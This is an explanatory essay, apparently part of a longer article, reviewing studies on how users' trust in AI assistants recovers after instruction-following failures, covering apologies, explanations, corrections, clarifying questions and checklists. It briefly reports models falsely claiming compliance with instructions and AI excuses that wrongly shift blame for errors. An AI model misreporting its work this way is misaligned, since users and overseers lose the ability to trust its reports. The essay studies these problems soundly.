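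The evidence for the last link is therefore the most mixed. Some people avoid using a system for tasks it has failed at, but often only for a while, and many continue as before. The claim that broken instructions make users check more is still an inference.

### When losing trust is justified

A loss of trust is a problem only if the user ends up trusting the system too little, which Ryser and colleagues call "undertrust". They call trusting it too much "overtrust". To tell which a user has, we need to know how reliable the system is as well as how much the user trusts it.

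The invented figures below show three copywriters who each expected a model to keep to their sentence limit 95% of the time, then lowered their expectations after a failure:

| How often the model keeps to the limit | Expectation before | Expectation after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 72% | well-calibrated trust |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | overtrust |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | undertrust |

The first copywriter lost 23 points of trust and is better off for it. The second lost only 5 and will still accept too many summaries without counting. The third started with an accurate expectation and overreacted to a rare mistake. If a study measured only the change in trust, the second copywriter would look like the best outcome and the third like the worst, even though the first ended with the most accurate view of the model.

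There is some direct evidence that less trust can help. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When its first answer was wrong, people with more trust in chatbots were less likely to reach the correct answer. The coefficient was −0.37, which means each additional point of trust reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 31% if the model was a standard logistic one. Trust helped when the chatbot was right. The experiment by Jones and colleagues also shows the danger of trusting a wrong answer, because the 67% of students who followed the assistant with a perfect record gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

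When a model breaks an instruction, that is good evidence about how it will handle similar instructions and weaker evidence about anything else. If it writes four sentences when asked for three, the copywriter has reason to count the sentences in the next summary, but has learned little about whether the stated battery life is correct. Similarly, one voice-assistant user interviewed by Baughan and colleagues kept using the assistant for music after it failed to recognise a band's name, but was wary of asking for other musicians with unusual names.

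Such selective distrust works only if a model's failures follow a pattern. If a model may fail after any small change to a prompt, users are justified in distrusting it more widely.

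## What restores trust after a failure

A copywriter asks for exactly three sentences about a lamp, gets four and complains. The model can respond in several ways, some of which give the copywriter more information than others:

| Response | Example | What the copywriter can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry about that." | almost nothing about the next summary |
| Explanation | "I didn't count the opening line." | when the mistake may recur, if the explanation is true |
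| Promise | "I'll keep to three from now on." | nothing until the next summary arrives |
| Correction | a new summary of three sentences | that the model can meet the limit after a complaint |
| Question before the next task | "Should I count the opening line?" | how the model reads the instruction |
| Evidence | "Sentences: 3, counted by a program" | that this summary meets the limit |

A response to a failure can raise trust without making that trust more accurate. If an apology leads the copywriter to expect a 90% success rate from a model that succeeds 70% of the time, it has produced overtrust. Most experiments on trust repair measure only whether trust or use recovers, and most study errors other than failures to follow instructions.

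### Apologies, promises and explanations

The University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes. After a mistake, the robot apologised, denied the fault, explained it or made a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses had fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy.

*When Robots Say No* (2025), a paper on robots' explanations, points out that the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover in between. But full recovery might not have been desirable, because people who trust a robot less after three mistakes may have judged it correctly. Connor Esterwood, who led the Michigan study, says robots should master a new task before trying to win back trust.

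*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on repeated robot failures, cites an experiment in which trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and failed again than when it did not respond to its failure at all. A chatbot that promises three-sentence answers "from now on" could easily break that promise, because models tend to follow an instruction less reliably as a conversation goes on.

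The wording of an apology can also affect trust, and people may forgive an AI less readily than a human expert. The company OwnYourAI's summary of the research paper *Apologizing artificial intelligence* describes two experiments. The tasks were estimating a weight, which has a correct answer, and scoring attractiveness, which does not. An AI or a human expert gave good advice at first, then made a large error. The advisor then did nothing, only apologised, or apologised and gave a cause for the error.

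The researchers measured reliance by weight of advice, which is usually calculated like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 60 kg, hears 80 kg and settles on 75 kg has a weight of advice of 0.75. After the error and apology, the average weight of advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. If this person's weight of advice fell by the same amounts and the next estimate was again 20 kg away, they would move only 6 kg towards the AI's estimate, or about 8 kg towards the human's.

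A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. In the weight task, reliance recovered more when the AI attributed the error to an outside cause (the information it had received did not include similar images) than to itself (it did not yet support certain features of the image). In the attractiveness task, giving a cause did not help reliance. The researchers suggest that people assume an AI's competence is fixed. Similarly, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people often avoided advice from algorithms because they assumed algorithms could not learn from mistakes, and that telling them otherwise reduced the avoidance.

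These methods can restore trust that the system has not earned. Both of the AI's excuses imply that it may misjudge the next similar image, so blaming an outside cause hardly gave people a better reason to rely on it. The researchers even consider that a false excuse might be acceptable in some situations, such as when it keeps people calm while they use a navigation aid. But if a chatbot wrongly blames the prompt for a fourth sentence, the copywriter may rewrite a clear prompt and stop counting the sentences. Saying that the chatbot learns from its mistakes could be equally misleading, since a correction often has no effect beyond the conversation unless the application saves it.

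Other evidence favours accepting blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants found AI agents more intelligent and likeable when the agents sincerely accepted blame than when they shifted it to others. The study was small and measured impressions, and people might like an agent more without relying on it more. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a study of online health advice, describes conflicting results on blame and suggests an apology works best when it matches what people expect of the system.

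In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people compared three kinds of chatbot apology: a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation, and an expression of sympathy. They generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured sympathy after gender-biased career advice and had no clear preference after an invented citation. Every apology came with the same successful correction, and participants were choosing for a fictional user, so the study shows which wording people like but not whether any wording restores trust.

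Explanations may affect whether people keep using an agent more than they affect stated trust. TU Dortmund reports an experiment in which 261 people saw a conversational agent fail and then try to regain their trust. Human-like responses and explanations restored trust about equally, but more people kept using the agent after an explanation. Continued use is good for users only if the agent works well enough. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* warns that explanations can inflate misplaced confidence. Explanations from a language model need particular care, because a model can write "I didn't count the opening line" whether or not that caused the failure.

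### Correcting the output

*Oops, I Did It Again* also cites an experiment in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. A chatbot can safely correct the copywriter's lamp summary without asking, because the copywriter can count the new sentences and still has the old version. A coding agent should be more cautious, because an unrequested correction might delete someone's work. The correction also has to succeed, and some models' output doesn't improve when they check and revise it.

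Users often start the correction. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Using a language model to classify the conversations, they found "friction" in 49.7% of them, meaning anything that slowed the user down, from a vague request to a false answer. They also used the model to classify whether the friction was productive, meaning it led to clarification, refinement or learning.

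Friction was productive in 61.8% of cases where users directly repaired the problem, for instance by correcting the output or supplying missing material. The figure was 81.5% when they challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Rewording the request was less successful than direct repair. This suggests the copywriter would do better to write "That's four sentences, please cut one" than to rephrase the original prompt.

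However, people choose their response to suit the problem, so some strategies may look better because people use them on easier problems. The researchers also refined each of the model's labels on only ten sample conversations, and they did not measure trust.

### When a question helps

A system can also try to prevent the next failure by asking a clarifying question before it starts work. Shao and colleagues attributed 18.8% of friction to vague requests alone and another 42.0% to vague requests that the model then misinterpreted. A good question might have prevented some of that friction.

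A question saves time on average if:

chance of a wrong guess × time to fix it > time to answer the question

If fixing a summary takes two minutes and answering a clarifying question takes ten seconds, asking saves time on average when the model would otherwise guess wrong more than about 8% of the time, assuming the answer lets the model get the summary right.

A question from the model can prevent a prompt contradiction only if the model might misread an instruction in the prompt. The lamp summary is for "readers new to the product", so the model could usefully ask whether those readers are also new to bicycle lamps. Asking whether to mention the battery or the beam first might lead to a summary the copywriter likes better, but it cannot prevent a contradiction, because the prompt did not specify an order. Asking how many sentences to write only delays a copywriter who has already said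 "exactly three", and the answer will not help if the model fails because it cannot count.

### What questions do to users

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the way people respond when an AI assistant breaks their instructions. Each of the 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Each decision had three explicit constraints, such as installation within one week, and three open preferences, such as whether to install the lock oneself. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's response reflected their answers. The other half got a response without being asked any questions.

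The researchers had prepared all the responses. For each participant, one response met every constraint and two broke one constraint each. The experiment therefore cannot show whether questions reduce errors, but it does show how they change what people do when an error remains:

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
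| Accepted correct responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted responses with a broken constraint unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who answered the questions were more satisfied, and the share of responses they wanted changed to suit their preferences fell from 19% to 11%. But they also accepted more responses that broke an explicit constraint. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct responses and 13 points for faulty ones, so answering questions hardly helped people tell the two apart.

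The questions also seem to have drawn attention away from constraints on the same topic. In one faulty response, the assistant respected a participant's wish to install the lock themselves but chose a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when the limit was one week. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a response when the broken constraint concerned a topic they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned another topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may have felt the topic was settled, or that the response looked right because it matched their preference. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

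The experiment found a change in reliance but no significant difference between the groups in general trust in the assistant. Most people who had answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the response more, but the comparison between groups is better evidence than these self-reports.

The effect on total time is unclear. People who answered questions spent about 46 seconds less on each response, but this excludes the time they spent answering. Some of the saving came from checking the responses less, which is no benefit when a response is wrong. Participants did not generally find the questions burdensome, rating the extra effort at 2.8 out of 7.

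### Whether a checklist helps

A system could instead show the user a list of constraints and mark the ones it has met. Users could benefit from help with checking. The participants in this experiment could see the constraints beside each response and had instructions to compare the two, but those who got no questions described the broken constraint in only 38% of the faulty responses.

Vague suspicion did not help much either. Across both groups, people accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time when they later said they had only suspected a problem, and 24% of the time when they said they had noticed the specific problem. A checklist that identified the broken constraint might help people who suspect a problem correct it, but the experiment did not test one.

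How much a tick is worth depends on how often it appears on bad outputs. Suppose a model keeps to the sentence limit 80% of the time. If a checker ticks a share *a* of the good summaries and a share *b* of the bad ones, then:

chance that a ticked summary meets the limit = 0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2b)

The figures below are invented:

| Source of the tick | Good summaries ticked | Bad summaries ticked | Chance that a ticked summary meets the limit |
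|---|---|---|---|
| The model, which ticks everything | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| An LLM judge | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| A verifier | 99% | 1% | over 99% |

The tick in the first row adds no information, so a copywriter who stops counting sentences because of it is reassured without evidence. This is a real danger because models have falsely stated in their work that they complied, both in training and in tests of office agents. A verifier's tick is much better evidence, but for the lamp summary it could cover only the sentence count and the ban on "innovative".

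An accurate checklist would therefore mark tone and suitability for newcomers as "not checked by a program". It could also list technical terms that the summary doesn't explain, so the copywriter can judge them. Evidence of whether the AI followed a process instruction should come from the tool log.

Even a correct checklist could mislead if readers took two ticks as approval of the whole summary. Zheng and colleagues suggest showing which requirements a system has explicitly checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions, but they warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could discourage further checking. Their results on questions make this plausible, since people overlooked a late delivery in a paragraph that met their other requirements.

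The evidence should also be visible without a click. Each paragraph in the experiment had a button that showed its sources, but people clicked at least one button for only 46% of responses without questions and 37% of responses with questions. A displayed count such as "Sentences: 4 (limit: 3)" is harder to miss than a link to a report.

Researchers could test whether a checklist helps by measuring how often people accept good and bad outputs with and without it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants who were given no questions accepted 61% of correct responses and 39% of faulty ones. A checklist that raised acceptance to 80% for correct responses and 58% for faulty ones would mainly reassure people, but if acceptance of faulty responses fell to 15% instead, the checklist would be helping them tell the two apart.
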